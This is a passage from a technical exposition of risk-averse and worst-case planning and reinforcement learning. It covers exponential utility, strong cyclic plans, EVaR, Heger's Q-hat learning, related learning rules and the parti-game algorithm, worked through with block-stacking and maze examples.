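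A planner can also get a wrong answer without any warning. Planners usually avoid infinite sums by solving the recursive equation for the value of each state. Here it is

```
u(on table)  =  (p/γ) · u(on table)  +  ((1−p)/γ) · u(stacked),      u(stacked) = −1
```

For p = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, this becomes u = 1.8u − 0.2, so u = +0.25. That is impossible, since −γ^c is always negative. Even an agent whose blocks are already stacked has a utility of −1. A planner that uses this value will therefore choose endless retries over painting, which has a utility of −8 if it takes three minutes.

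Koenig and Simmons trace the error to loops whose rewritten "probability" is greater than one, here 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. They suggest restricting the algorithm's starting values or extending it slightly. The starting value matters because a planner can also solve the equation by guessing u, computing a new u from the right-hand side, and repeating. Only a guess of exactly 0.25 stays the same, while a guess of 0 leads to −0.2, then −0.56, then −1.21, and so on towards minus infinity, which is the correct value.

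### When never finishing seems acceptable

A risk-seeking agent has the opposite fault. For example, at γ = 2 it prefers a plan with a 50% chance of finishing in one minute and a 50% chance of never finishing to a plan that is certain to take three minutes. It values the gamble as much as a certain two minutes, whereas a risk-neutral or risk-averse agent would value it at minus infinity.

The difference comes from the shape of the utility function. When γ is above 1, γ^c falls towards zero as the cost grows, so never finishing has utility zero and is barely worse than finishing very late. At γ = 10, a one percent chance of finishing in a minute is as good as finishing in three minutes for sure, and a max-max planner accepts any chance, however small.

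Koenig and Simmons defend such a plan by saying that there is "absolutely no problem" with it under utility theory. This defence is fair when the harm from failure is limited, as in their robot contest, where never finishing is no worse than coming second. It is weaker if the designer chose exponential utility for convenience and a robot that never returns would be a serious loss.

They don't offer the same defence for the risk-averse agent. The risk-seeking agent at least ranks its options by finite utilities, while the risk-averse agent may be unable to rank them.

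Their remedy for the risk-seeking agent's gambles is to remove the states from which the goal cannot be reached. This works because a plan that gets stuck in one of the remaining states has utility zero there, while any route from that state to the goal has positive utility. At least one such route exists, so a plan that gets stuck cannot be the best one.

### A nature that may delay but not block

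Planners for nondeterministic domains also have to handle retries, but without probabilities. In 2003, Alessandro Cimatti and colleagues distinguished three classes of plan. A *weak* plan reaches the goal in at least one possible execution. A *strong* plan reaches it in every possible execution. A *strong cyclic* plan may loop, but from every state it can lead to, the agent can still reach the goal by continuing to follow it.

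The three plans discussed so far fall into different classes. For each plan, the table gives the most demanding class it belongs to and its certainty equivalents for different attitudes to risk.

| Plan | Class | Worst case | γ = 0.5 | Average | γ = 2 | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint for three minutes | strong | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Stack until it works, p = 0.9 | strong cyclic | −∞ | −∞ | −10 | −3.46 | −1 |
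| Finish in one minute or never, at even odds | weak | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | −2 | −1 |

In a course on *AI Planning*, Nebel and Mattmüller (2014) describe a strong plan as a winning strategy against an opponent. It can reach the goal without visiting any state twice, so it takes fewer steps than there are states. But no strong plan exists if the only useful action may have no effect. Their example is hitting a coconut to break it. Stacking two blocks with an unreliable gripper has the same structure.

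*OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) describes how to find both kinds of plan by searching backwards from the goal. A strong planner looks for states in which some action is certain to lead to a state it has already covered. It adds these states and repeats the search until it has covered the starting state or can go no further. If a strong plan exists, this method finds one with the fewest steps in the worst case. A strong cyclic planner does the same, but when it finds no such state, it also accepts one in which an action *may* lead to a covered state. For the two blocks, a strong planner stops at once because no move is certain to work. A strong cyclic planner accepts the move and produces a plan that repeats it.

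Such a plan reaches the goal only if nature eventually lets the move succeed. Planning researchers call this assumption *fairness*. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, compare two versions of it. Under *stochastic fairness*, chance selects the outcome, and every possible outcome has a probability above zero, though the planner may not know the probabilities. *State-action fairness* requires only that if the agent takes an action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome also occurs infinitely often, and its definition doesn't involve chance.

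If the agent only has to reach a goal, the two versions are equivalent. A plan that needs only finite memory succeeds against every nature that is fair in the second sense exactly when it succeeds with probability one. The exact probabilities don't matter as long as every possible outcome has a probability above zero. A strong cyclic planner can therefore guarantee eventual success without knowing whether the gripper works one time in two or one time in a thousand.

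The two versions differ when the goal concerns the order of events. Aminof and colleagues describe a system with a left, a middle and a right position. It always returns from either end to the middle, and from the middle it may go left or right. If nature alternates strictly between left and right, it satisfies state-action fairness, since both outcomes occur infinitely often. An agent that wants to visit the left end twice in a row, with only the middle in between, then never succeeds, though it would eventually succeed if the outcomes were random. State-action fairness therefore still allows nature to work against the agent, as long as it doesn't rule out any outcome forever. Aminof and colleagues found that several published algorithms had confused the two versions.

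The max-min planner rejects the retry plan, but the plan is acceptable if we assume fairness. That assumption does not indicate how long the agent will have to wait. The grippers that fail 60 and 90 percent of the time both yield strong cyclic plans, and the definition of a strong cyclic plan does not rank the better one higher. The assumption can also be false. A gripper with a burnt-out motor fails every time, and an agent that relies on fairness keeps trying. Strong plans remain attractive where fairness cannot be guaranteed, and researchers still develop planners for them, such as *FONDANT* (2026).

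### When the values are finite

Discounting would also get rid of the infinite values, because later costs would count for less and less. Liu and Koenig object that discounting models interest on investments, which human life, for example, often doesn't earn. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, show that a risk-averse agent can't treat discounting by a factor of 0.9 per step as equivalent to a process that continues with probability 0.9 after each step, as a risk-neutral agent can. If each step costs 0.2, both are worth −2 to a risk-neutral agent. The discounted total is certain, so it is still worth −2 to a risk-averse agent, but the total for the process that may stop is random, as in the stacking plan with a lower cost per attempt, and its value falls as the agent becomes more risk-averse.

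Su and colleagues therefore leave costs undiscounted and ask when the values are finite. They assume that every plan eventually ends with probability one, which guarantees finite values for a risk-neutral agent but not for a risk-averse one. For each plan, they form a matrix of the products p·γ^r for all moves between unfinished states. Its *spectral radius*, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is the long-run factor by which these products grow per step. The plan's value can be finite only if this factor is below 1. In the two-block problem, the matrix is the single number p/γ, so the condition becomes p < γ.

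With more states, whether the value is finite depends on the whole loop. Suppose one action fails with probability 0.9 and leaves the agent in a second state, where another action fails with probability 0.2 and sends it back. Each action takes a minute, and if either succeeds, the agent is done. At γ = 0.5, the first failure has a factor of 1.8 and the second a factor of 0.4, so a full round multiplies the harm by 0.72. Because this is less than 1, the value from the first state is finite, at −3.46, even though a plan that only retried the first action would not have a finite value.

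Su and colleagues prove that if the best achievable value is finite, a plan with one fixed action per state achieves it, and that plan's equations have only one solution. Rewards can be positive, negative or mixed, whereas earlier work required them all to have the same sign. The proof also shows that a more complicated plan cannot have a finite value if all the simple ones are infinitely bad.

They give three ways of computing the best plan. One updates the values repeatedly, starting from zero. Another is policy iteration, which needs a starting plan with a finite value, and they know of no practical way to find one. The third is linear programming, which minimises the sum of the states' utilities under the constraint that no state's utility is lower than any available action would give it. With γ = 0.5, a gripper that fails 90 percent of the time and the option of painting, the constraints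 are

```
u  ≥  1.8u − 0.2       (keep stacking; the same as  u ≤ 0.25)
u  ≥  −8               (paint for three minutes)
```

The smallest permitted u is −8, so the agent paints. The false solution of 0.25 is now an upper bound, so it does not affect the result. Without the option of painting, u has no lower bound, and the solver reports this instead of returning a wrong number.

In his original problem of choosing between two bad grippers, though, the agent would still get minus infinity for both. Su and colleagues avoid this with a different criterion, *entropic value at risk* (EVaR). It has a parameter α between 0 and 1, with smaller values for more cautious agents. Write θ for the strength of risk aversion, |ln γ|. Then

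```
EVaR  =  highest value, over all θ > 0, of   [ certainty equivalent at θ  −  ln(1/α) / θ ]
```

The second term is a penalty that is large for small θ. The formula takes the highest value over all θ, so any θ at which the certainty equivalent is minus infinity doesn't affect the result. At α = 0.2, the gripper that fails 60 percent of the time is worth about −8.3 and the one that fails 90 percent of the time about −38.4, so the agent can correctly choose the more reliable one. The worst fifth of executions with the less reliable gripper take about 25 minutes on average, so a value of −38.4 is quite pessimistic. As α approaches 0, the criterion turns into the worst case and the values become infinite again.

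The planner finds a plan by solving the problem for a finite list of θ values and keeping the best result. Su and colleagues tried this on a gambling problem in which the gambler wins each bet with probability 0.68, can quit at any time and must stop at seven units of capital. At α = 0.2, the gambler always quits immediately. At α = 0.4, the gambler bets one unit at a time but never bets the last one, and so ends with one unit or seven. At α = 0.9, the gambler makes larger bets and sometimes loses everything.

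An agent that doesn't know the probabilities has to learn the values from experience. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Hau and colleagues, 2025) adapts *Q-learning*, a method that keeps an estimate for each action in each state and corrects it after every attempt. Let z be what the agent has just observed minus its estimate. Ordinary Q-learning changes the estimate in proportion to z, while the risk-averse version changes it in proportion to 1 − γ^z. At γ = 0.5, an observation 3 above the estimate raises it by 0.875 times the step size, while an observation 3 below lowers it by 7 times the step size.

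If the true value is minus infinity, the estimate keeps falling, so the algorithm sets bounds on z and returns minus infinity when z leaves them. Bounds that are too narrow can make it miss a good solution, and wide ones make it slower to detect that a value is infinite. Su and colleagues prove that, within suitable bounds, the estimates converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The usual proof for Q-learning doesn't apply because it relies on each update bringing different estimates closer together, whereas the update u → 1.8u − 0.2 drives them apart. *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Su, 2025) establishes exactly when the updates used in planning do bring estimates together.

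In tests at α = 0.2, the learned values matched those from linear programming after about 20,000 samples, both for the gambler and for a walk beside a cliff. Over 48,000 simulated walks, the plan for α = 0.2 averaged 1.92 and always ended above zero, while the less cautious plan for α = 0.6 averaged −0.074. EVaR is never higher than the average, so it is negative for the less cautious plan, but it is positive for the cautious plan because every walk ended above zero. The cautious plan must therefore be the better one even at α = 0.6. Either the algorithm had not found the best plan for that setting, or the published figures contain a mistake.

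## Learning from the worst outcome seen: Heger's Q̂-learning

Matthias Heger adapted Q-learning to the extreme case of risk aversion, an agent that considers only the worst outcome, some thirty years before Su and colleagues adapted it to agents with exponential utility in 2025. His "Risikoloses Reinforcement-Lernen" ("Risk-free reinforcement learning") of 1992 is the first of two AI studies with extremely risk-averse agents that Koenig and Simmons cite.

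In *reinforcement learning*, an agent starts without knowing the probabilities or costs and improves its plan by trying actions. Most reinforcement learning researchers considered a policy optimal if it minimised the average total cost, with later costs discounted. In *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Heger (1994) objected that the average can be an unreliable and even "treacherous" basis for decisions. Decision theorists had proposed many other criteria, but most researchers in the field had ignored them.

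García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce one of Heger's examples. Two policies in a three-state problem earn average rewards of 311 + 2β and 310 + 2β, where β is the discount factor. The first policy can earn as little as 44 + 2β, while the second never earns less than its average. An agent that maximises the average therefore risks ending up 266 worse off to gain 1 on average. Heger proposed judging each policy by its worst possible total instead. The example is a good argument against relying on averages, but it doesn't show that only the worst case should count, because a moderately risk-averse agent might also choose the second policy.

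### Two learning rules

In ordinary Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, Q(s,a) is the agent's estimate of the total cost if it takes action a in state s and then acts well. After each attempt, it knows the immediate cost c and the next state s′, and it can compute a new figure x by adding the discounted estimate for the best action in s′. It then moves its old estimate a fraction η, the *learning rate*, of the way towards x. Heger's rule, *Q̂-learning*, keeps whichever of the two numbers is larger:

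```
new figure      x = c + β · min_a′ Q(s′,a′)

Q-learning      Q(s,a)  ←  (1−η) · Q(s,a) + η · x
Q̂-learning      Q̂(s,a)  ←  max( Q̂(s,a), x )          (with x computed from Q̂)
```

The tower problem shows the difference. Painting takes three minutes, and moving the white block takes one, or four if the block rolls away and the agent then has to paint. If the gripper works half the time, moving takes 2.5 minutes on average. Every run ends after at most two actions, so we can leave out discounting (β = 1).

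Both learners start with all estimates at zero and always choose the action with the lower estimate. The ordinary learner uses η = 1/n on its nth try of an action, so its estimate is the average of all the figures so far. We assume both begin with a move and have the same luck.

| Attempt | What happens | Q̂ for moving | Ordinary Q for moving | Either estimate for painting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
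| 1 | move works | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | agent paints | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | move fails, agent paints | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | move works | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | move fails, agent paints | 4 | 1.75 | 3 |

The first drop, on attempt 3, doesn't change either estimate for moving. The agent has not yet been in the state where the block has rolled away, so its estimate there is still zero and the new figure is 1 + 0. It then paints and learns that this state costs 3. On the second drop the new figure is 1 + 3 = 4. The Q̂-learner now paints every time, because 3 is less than 4. The ordinary learner goes on moving, and its estimate approaches 2.5 if it continues to do so.

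### Estimates that only rise

A Q̂ estimate can never fall, so it has to start low enough. If the estimate for painting started at 10, experience could never bring it down to 3. *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996) states that, for rewards, the initial estimates must be better than the true worst-case values. For costs, that means lower, and zero is low enough if no cost is negative. These optimistic starting estimates also make untried actions look attractive, so the agent tends to try them.

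The rule then finds the correct values. If no estimate is above its true worst-case value, no new figure can be above that value either, since a single outcome can't be worse than the worst one. The estimates therefore only rise and never pass the true values, so they must settle. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, every possible outcome keeps occurring, so the estimates can only settle where no outcome would raise them further. With β below 1, only the true values meet this condition. Littman and Szepesvári proved convergence for a more general version of Heger's rule.

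Ordinary Q-learning also requires the agent to keep trying everything, but it adds conditions on the learning rates. Their sum must be infinite, so that the agent can correct any early error, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the estimates settle down. The rates 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both. Q̂-learning has no learning rate, as Tosatto (2018) notes in *Risk Aware Reinforcement Learning*, because its estimate is the worst figure seen so far.

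As in max-min planning, the probabilities of the outcomes do not affect the final estimates, only how long the agent takes to reach them.

Discounting changes the result if an agent can retry forever. In the two-block stacking problem without discounting, each failure raises the estimate by another minute, so the estimate grows without limit, matching the infinite worst-case cost. With β = 0.9, the estimate instead approaches 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the agent would choose to risk failing forever over a sure cost of 12.

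Q̂-learning never corrects an overestimate, which is a serious weakness in practice. Suppose a faulty sensor once reports that a one-minute move took 500 minutes. If an ordinary learner averages its observations, a thousand correct ones reduce the effect of the error to about half a minute, but the Q̂ estimate stays at 500 or more forever. It also stays high if the gripper really did cause a long delay but someone has since repaired it.

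### Disasters the agent has not met

A max-min planner starts with a list of every possible outcome, but a Q̂-learner plans for the worst outcome it has seen so far. It therefore treats a dangerous action as safe until the first disaster. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster on each try, the chance that the learner has seen no disaster after 1,000 tries is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. After 3,000 tries it is still about 5 percent.

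Even seeing the worst outcome once may not be enough. In the tower problem, the agent had to drop the block twice before its estimate for moving rose. If the gripper drops one block in 1,000, the agent has about a 74 percent chance of seeing fewer than two drops in 1,000 moves.

Littman and Szepesvári describe a different kind of learner, which records the outcomes it has seen and plans with this record. It would need only one drop. If it plans for the worst case, it doesn't have to estimate how likely outcomes are, only which ones are possible, and it can treat any outcome it has never observed as impossible. Once it has dropped the block and painted, it can work out that moving may cost 4. A designer could also delete a false entry from the record. However, the agent needs more memory and computation. The parti-game algorithm, from the other study of extreme risk aversion that Koenig and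 Simmons cite, also plans with the worst outcomes observed so far.

Neither kind of learner can avoid the first disaster. García and Fernández point out that an agent without outside knowledge has to visit a dangerous state before it can recognise the danger, which can mean a crash for a helicopter learning to hover.

Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study the worst-case objective under the name "Worst Path RL". They define an agent's *regret* in each run as the difference between the best achievable worst-case reward and the worst-case reward of the plan the agent used. They prove that the total regret of their algorithm stays below a constant, however many runs the agent makes. For a milder criterion, which averages over a fixed fraction of the worst next states, their bound on the regret grows with the square root of the number of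 runs. The difference makes sense because an agent needs to see an outcome only once to know that it is possible, while its estimate of how often the outcome occurs can always improve a little.

A constant can still be large if the decisive outcome is rare. Du and colleagues also leave open how an agent could tell that its plan is good enough and stop learning. An agent that estimates averages can calculate a margin of error that shrinks as the data grow, but they found no such margin for the minimum. A thousand uneventful tries suggest that a disaster is unlikely but do not rule it out, and this criterion treats any disaster with a probability above zero as if it were certain.

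### A common theory for averages and worst cases

Littman and Szepesvári showed that Q-learning and Heger's method are special cases of one theory. They start from the recursive equation for the value of a state and leave open how the agent summarises the possible outcomes:

```
V(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + β · summary_s′ V(s′) ]
```

Averaging over the possible outcomes gives an ordinary Markov decision process, while taking the minimum over all outcomes with nonzero probability gives Heger's criterion. The rule for choosing actions can vary too, so the theory also covers games in which two players take turns, one maximising and the other minimising.

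The summary must be a *non-expansion*, meaning that if each outcome's value changes by at most some amount, the summary changes by no more than that amount. The average, minimum, maximum and median are all non-expansions. The most common value is not, because a tiny change in one outcome's value can make a quite different value the most common. If both the summary and the choice of action are non-expansions and β is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, which a planner reaches by updating the values repeatedly.

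The same property limits the damage from inaccurate estimates. Most real problems have too many states for a table, so the agent uses an approximation such as a neural network, and the learning rule may then not converge to the right values. Researchers had already analysed how much an agent loses on average by acting on such approximations, and Heger (1996) extended the analysis to the worst case in *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*.

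A simple bound shows how the two are related. Suppose every state's value is off by at most ε. The error can make the agent prefer an action that is worse by up to 2βε, since it may overrate one action and underrate another. If it makes such a mistake at every step, the discounted losses add up to

```
2βε · (1 + β + β² + …)  =  2βε / (1−β)
```

The bound holds for worst-case values as well as averages, because an error of ε in every outcome shifts the average and the minimum by at most ε. With β = 0.9, an error of one minute per state can cause a loss of up to 18 minutes.

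### An investor who never invests

In *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998) objected that Heger's criterion is too restrictive for most applications. It gives full weight to events so rare that they never happen in practice, and the resulting policies do worse on average than the application requires. Their example was an investment manager who, under this criterion, would not invest at all.

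Their alternative keeps the averaging but makes the agent react more strongly to bad surprises than to good ones. The strength of this bias is a number κ between −1 and 1. With x as before and d = x − Q(s,a), the rule for costs is

```
Q(s,a)  ←  Q(s,a) + η · (1+κ) · d      if d > 0   (worse than expected)
Q(s,a)  ←  Q(s,a) + η · (1−κ) · d      otherwise
```

At κ = 0, the rule is ordinary Q-learning. As κ approaches 1, the agent's policy approaches the one that is best in the worst case. Negative values make the agent risk-seeking. The rule converges for every κ strictly between −1 and 1, but more slowly when κ is close to either limit.

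In the tower problem with the gripper that works half the time, the estimated cost of moving settles at 2.5 + 1.5κ, so the agent paints if κ is above 1/3. For an action with two possible outcomes, the rule in effect multiplies the odds of the worse one by (1+κ)/(1−κ). At κ = 0.9 this factor is 19, which raises the estimate a lot if failures are common but only a little for a gripper that fails once in a thousand moves. With that gripper, the agent starts painting only when κ is about 0.999. As with exponential utility, rare failures change the choice only when the risk parameter is very close to its extreme.

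Neuneier and Mihatsch tested the rule on an artificial stock whose price tends to rise but is more likely to drop suddenly the higher it gets. The investor can hold cash or stock and pays a fee to switch from cash to stock. At κ = 0.3, the investor became slightly more reluctant to buy, and at κ = 0.8 also more reluctant to keep stock already bought. At κ = 0.9, the policy chose stock in only five cases. The worst-case policy never chose it, because the price could always fall and cash could not lose money.

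They also simulated 10,000 investment histories for each of three policies, starting from a state in which the price was likely to drop soon. The policies for κ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4 made fewer losses than the risk-neutral one, while the distribution of gains hardly changed. This is an advantage over penalizing variance, which also penalizes unusually large gains.

Neuneier and Mihatsch rejected exponential utility too, partly because they saw no way to learn it from experience without first estimating the probabilities. That objection no longer holds. García and Fernández mention a Q-learning variant for exponential utility that Vivek Borkar published in the early 2000s, and Su and colleagues have since developed one for undiscounted rewards.

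### Mixing worst and ordinary outcomes

According to García and Fernández, Heger proposed a milder criterion in 1994 that ignores bad results whose probability is below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of one percent, a gripper that drops one block in 1,000 counts as perfectly reliable. The agent then has to estimate probabilities again, at least well enough to tell whether they are below the threshold.

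In 2003, Chris Gaskett tested Q̂-learning in a grid with a cliff, where moves sometimes went in the wrong direction. García and Fernández report that the agent was so pessimistic that it never reached the goal. This is probably because enough slips in a row could carry the agent over the edge from almost anywhere, so every route had a terrible worst case.

Gaskett's own rule computes the new figure from both the best and the worst action in the next state. He called its weight β, but we write w to distinguish it from the discount factor:

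```
x = c + β · [ (1−w) · min_a′ Q(s′,a′)  +  w · max_a′ Q(s′,a′) ]
```

At w = 0.5 the agent was about as pessimistic as the Q̂-learner, but it did sometimes reach the goal.

The tower problem is a counterexample to García and Fernández's claim that Gaskett's rule becomes the minimax algorithm at one end of its range. After a drop, the agent can only paint, so its best and worst actions are the same and w makes no difference. With the gripper that works half the time, the agent values moving at 2.5 even at w = 1 and never switches to painting. Gaskett's rule uses the agent's own worst next action instead of the worst outcome nature can produce, which Heger's rule uses. Tosatto also notes that Gaskett's method doesn't truly optimise the worst case, though he says it works better in practice.

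Near a cliff, the two kinds of pessimism can lead to similar behavior. Suppose that at the edge, an agent's best action has an estimated cost of 10 and stepping off costs 100. The rule assigns this position a cost of 14.5 with w = 0.05, and 55 with w = 0.5. The agent therefore keeps away from the edge, as if it expected to step off.

Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, give this odd assumption a sensible meaning. In their method, Q(κ), the weight is the probability that an attacker takes control of the agent in the next state and picks its worst action. The systems they want to protect include power grids and traffic networks. The estimates converge to the best values for a world with such attacks if the weight stays fixed, and to the ordinary values if it shrinks to zero.

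The agent can prepare for an attack without having experienced one, which Heger's learner can't do. But the designer has to specify how likely an attack is and what the attacker would do. Klima and colleagues also allow for other problems, such as a fault that makes the agent act at random. In their experiments, the method did better than the standard ones both early in learning and at the end, and it tolerated small errors in the assumed probability.

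García and Fernández object more generally that pessimistic learning distorts the agent's estimates, so they no longer reflect what its actions are worth in the long run. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes a way to limit pessimism to the choice of action. An attacker slightly falsifies what the agent observes, so the agent considers every state that could have produced the observation and picks the action with the best worst-case value. It still updates its estimates with the ordinary Q-learning target.

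Some learners for teams of agents have the opposite bias. When several agents learn at once, a bad result may be due to a teammate's exploration, so it can make sense to discount it. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes *distributed Q-learning*, in which an agent updates its estimate only when a result is better than expected, and *hysteretic Q-learning*, in which it also learns from worse results but at a lower rate. Learning rates of 0.1 for better-than-expected results and 0.01 for worse ones correspond to κ = −0.82 in Neuneier and Mihatsch's rule. Distributed Q-learning with a learning rate of 1 is Heger's rule with the best outcome seen in place of the worst. In the tower problem, which has no teammates, such a learner would keep reaching for the white block after one success, even if the gripper almost always dropped it.

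## An imaginary adversary that decides where to look closer: the parti-game algorithm

Koenig and Simmons's other example of extreme risk aversion is a study by Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson, who assume the worst for a different reason than Heger. They wanted robots to learn their way through continuous spaces, in which a state consists of real numbers, such as the coordinates of a position in a room or the angles of an arm's joints. There are infinitely many states, so a planner usually divides the space into boxes, called *cells*, and treats each cell as a single state. If the cells are small, there are quickly too many of them. Dividing each joint's range into ten, for example, gives a nine-joint arm a billion cells. But large cells can hide obstacles or the gaps between them.

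Their algorithm, *parti-game*, starts with large cells and divides them only where it has to. It finds these places by planning against an imaginary adversary. Moore presented it at a conference in 1993 in *The Parti-game Algorithm for Variable Resolution Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional State-spaces*, and Moore and Atkeson (1995) gave a fuller account in a journal paper with the same title. They build up the algorithm in four stages, starting with a simple planner that knows the whole map. They then make the planner assume the worst, take away the map so that the robot has to learn, and finally let the size of the cells vary.

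### An average that hides a dead end

Their example is a maze of six square cells with a barrier near the bottom right:

```
   1        2            3 (goal)
   4        5 (start)    6
```

In each cell, the robot chooses a neighbouring cell to aim for. A simple controller then steers it straight towards the centre of that cell until the robot leaves its current cell or gets stuck. The controller is "greedy", meaning it doesn't plan a way around obstacles.

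The simplest planner assumes that every move starts from the centre of a cell. A robot at the centre of cell 5 can reach cell 6, and a robot at the centre of cell 6 can reach cell 3, so the planner chooses the route 5 → 6 → 3. But a robot coming from cell 5 enters cell 6 to the left of the barrier and can't reach cell 3 from there.

Averaging over all positions in a cell seems like an obvious remedy. A robot that aims for cell 6 gets there from about 65 percent of the positions in cell 5, and one that aims for cell 3 gets there from 91 percent of the positions in cell 6. If the planner treats these shares as the chances that an attempt succeeds, the expected length of the route is

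```
1/0.65 + 1/0.91  =  1.54 + 1.10  =  2.64 moves
```

The route 5 → 4 → 1 → 2 → 3 is guaranteed to work but takes four moves, so the planner still chooses the blocked route.

The calculation treats each retry as a new draw, as with the unreliable gripper. But a robot stuck against a barrier is in the same place when it tries again, so it fails again. The 91 percent figure also doesn't apply to a robot arriving from cell 5, because it always enters the part of cell 6 from which the move fails. What can happen next depends on where in the cell the robot is, not only on which cell it is in, so the Markov assumption is false for cells. Moore and Atkeson point out that other ways of describing the cells with probabilities have the same problem.

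### The worst position in the cell

The worst-case planner assumes that, after the robot has chosen a cell to aim for, an adversary can put it anywhere in its current cell before it starts to move. Write J(i) for the number of moves from cell i to the goal under this assumption. Then

```
J(goal)  =  0
J(i)     =  1 + min_k  max_j  J(j)

            k = a neighbour of i that the robot can aim for
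            j = a cell where it can end up if it starts somewhere in i and aims for k
```

This is the worst-case equation for planning with a penalty of 1 per move. Moore's robot moves deterministically and can always sense its exact position. The outcome is uncertain only because the planner uses only the cell the robot is in, not its position within the cell, so "nature" here represents the coarseness of the planner's map.

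In the six-cell maze, the moves 2 → 3, 1 → 2 and 4 → 1 work from every position, so cells 2, 1 and 4 have values of 1, 2 and 3. If the robot is in cell 6 and aims for cell 3, the adversary puts it in the bottom left corner, where it gets stuck. If it aims for cell 5, the adversary puts it in the bottom right corner, where it also gets stuck. The adversary can therefore keep the robot in cell 6 forever, so cell 6 has an infinite value, as in the two-block stacking problem. Moore and Atkeson call a cell with an infinite value a *losing cell*.

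Aiming for cell 6 from cell 5 therefore counts as infinitely many moves. Aiming for cell 2 must also fail from some positions, since otherwise the robot would have a safe route of two moves. The planner chooses the safe route through cell 4, which takes at most 1 + 3 = 4 moves. A robot that follows the plan from a cell with a finite value n is guaranteed to reach the goal in at most n moves, wherever in the cell it starts.

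To keep this guarantee, the planner gives up on some easy problems. Moore and Atkeson give the example of an almost empty maze with two small triangular blocks. If the robot aims for the cell above the start cell, the adversary can put it just below one block. If it aims for the cell to the right, the adversary can put it just to the left of the other. The planner therefore marks the start cell as lost, although very few positions in it would obstruct either move.

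### Only failures that have happened

A robot without a map has to learn where its moves lead, so for each move it records the cell it was in, the cell it aimed for and the cell where it ended up. Moore and Atkeson let the adversary choose only among the outcomes that the robot has observed for a move. A small block that the robot never runs into therefore has no effect on the plan. The planner assumes that an untried move will succeed, and it solves the game again whenever the robot observes a new outcome.

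Suppose the robot starts in cell 5 of the six-cell maze without any records. The routes through cells 2 and 6 both appear to take two moves, and we assume the robot tries cell 6 first. It enters cell 6, aims for cell 3 and gets stuck. The record now contains only a failure for that move, so the robot goes back to cell 5 and tries cell 2. If the barrier blocks that move too, the robot takes the best remaining route, through cell 4, and reaches the goal.

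The robot thus explores only moves that could be part of a short route, and it may never visit large parts of the maze. However, a finite value no longer guarantees success, because a move can still have a bad outcome that the robot has not observed. Moore and Atkeson conjecture that the robot will still reach the goal in a limited number of moves if the worst-case planner with a full map could guarantee success from every position.

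Relying on a single bad outcome is more reasonable here than it was for Heger's learner. In a world without chance, a move that failed once will fail every time the robot tries it from exactly the same position. The planner is too pessimistic only in assuming that the move will also fail from everywhere else in the cell.

### Dividing the cells along the border

If the robot is in a losing cell, the planner with fixed cells stops. Moore and Atkeson instead treat an infinite value as a sign that the map is too coarse. The averaging planner gives no such sign, because it assigns the blocked route a finite value of 2.64.

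Dividing the robot's own cell does not always help. If all its neighbours are losing cells too, the smaller cells will also be losing. But if a path to the goal exists and the robot can't jump, the path must cross from a losing cell to a non-losing one. The planner has found no such crossing, so its cells must be too coarse to show a gap somewhere along the border between losing and non-losing cells. Parti-game therefore takes every losing cell that touches a non-losing one, along with those non-losing neighbours, and halves each along its longest side. Dividing the cells on both sides of the border prevents huge cells from ending up next to tiny ones.

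The algorithm then deletes all records that involve the old cells. It has no records for the new cells, so it assumes the robot can move between them, and the robot starts looking for a way through. A cell's value can become finite again after a division, whereas Heger's estimates can never improve.

*Speeding up the Parti-Game Algorithm* (Likhachev and Koenig, 2002) illustrates this with an example of twelve cells, in which each move costs 6. At first, the robot appears to be three moves from the goal, at a cost of 18. After obstacles block two of its three possible moves, the cost rises to 30, and after the third move fails too, it becomes infinite. Parti-game then splits the robot's cell and each of its three neighbours in two, and the robot tries again.

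In this example, a failed move leaves the robot in its old cell. If that were always so, the planner would not need an adversary. It could delete the failed moves and look for the shortest route among the rest. But Likhachev and Koenig point out that a robot aiming for one cell can also end up in a third, depending on where it starts. Moore and Atkeson show a case in which the adversary can use such outcomes to send the robot back and forth between two cells forever.

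Parti-game begins with just two cells, one for the goal region and one for everything else. It never divides the goal cell.

### Tests in mazes, on hills and with a nine-joint arm

Moore and Atkeson tested parti-game in simulations. In one maze, the robot starts in an almost enclosed area and has to find a narrow gap. A barrier also surrounds the goal, but its gap is wider, and the robot finds it using much larger cells. For comparison, they ran two learning methods, Q-learning and *prioritized sweeping*, on a grid of 50 × 50 cells. Prioritized sweeping builds a model from the observed moves and first updates the values that are likely to change most. The table shows how many steps the robot took before each method settled on a path, and how many times the method updated a cell's value.

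| Method | Steps | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Parti-game | 954 | 20,682 |
| Prioritized sweeping, goal known | 4,362 | 24,879 |
| Q-learning, goal known | 13,526 | 13,526 |
| Prioritized sweeping, goal unknown | 11,416 | 340,680 |
| Q-learning, goal unknown | 186,140 | 186,140 |

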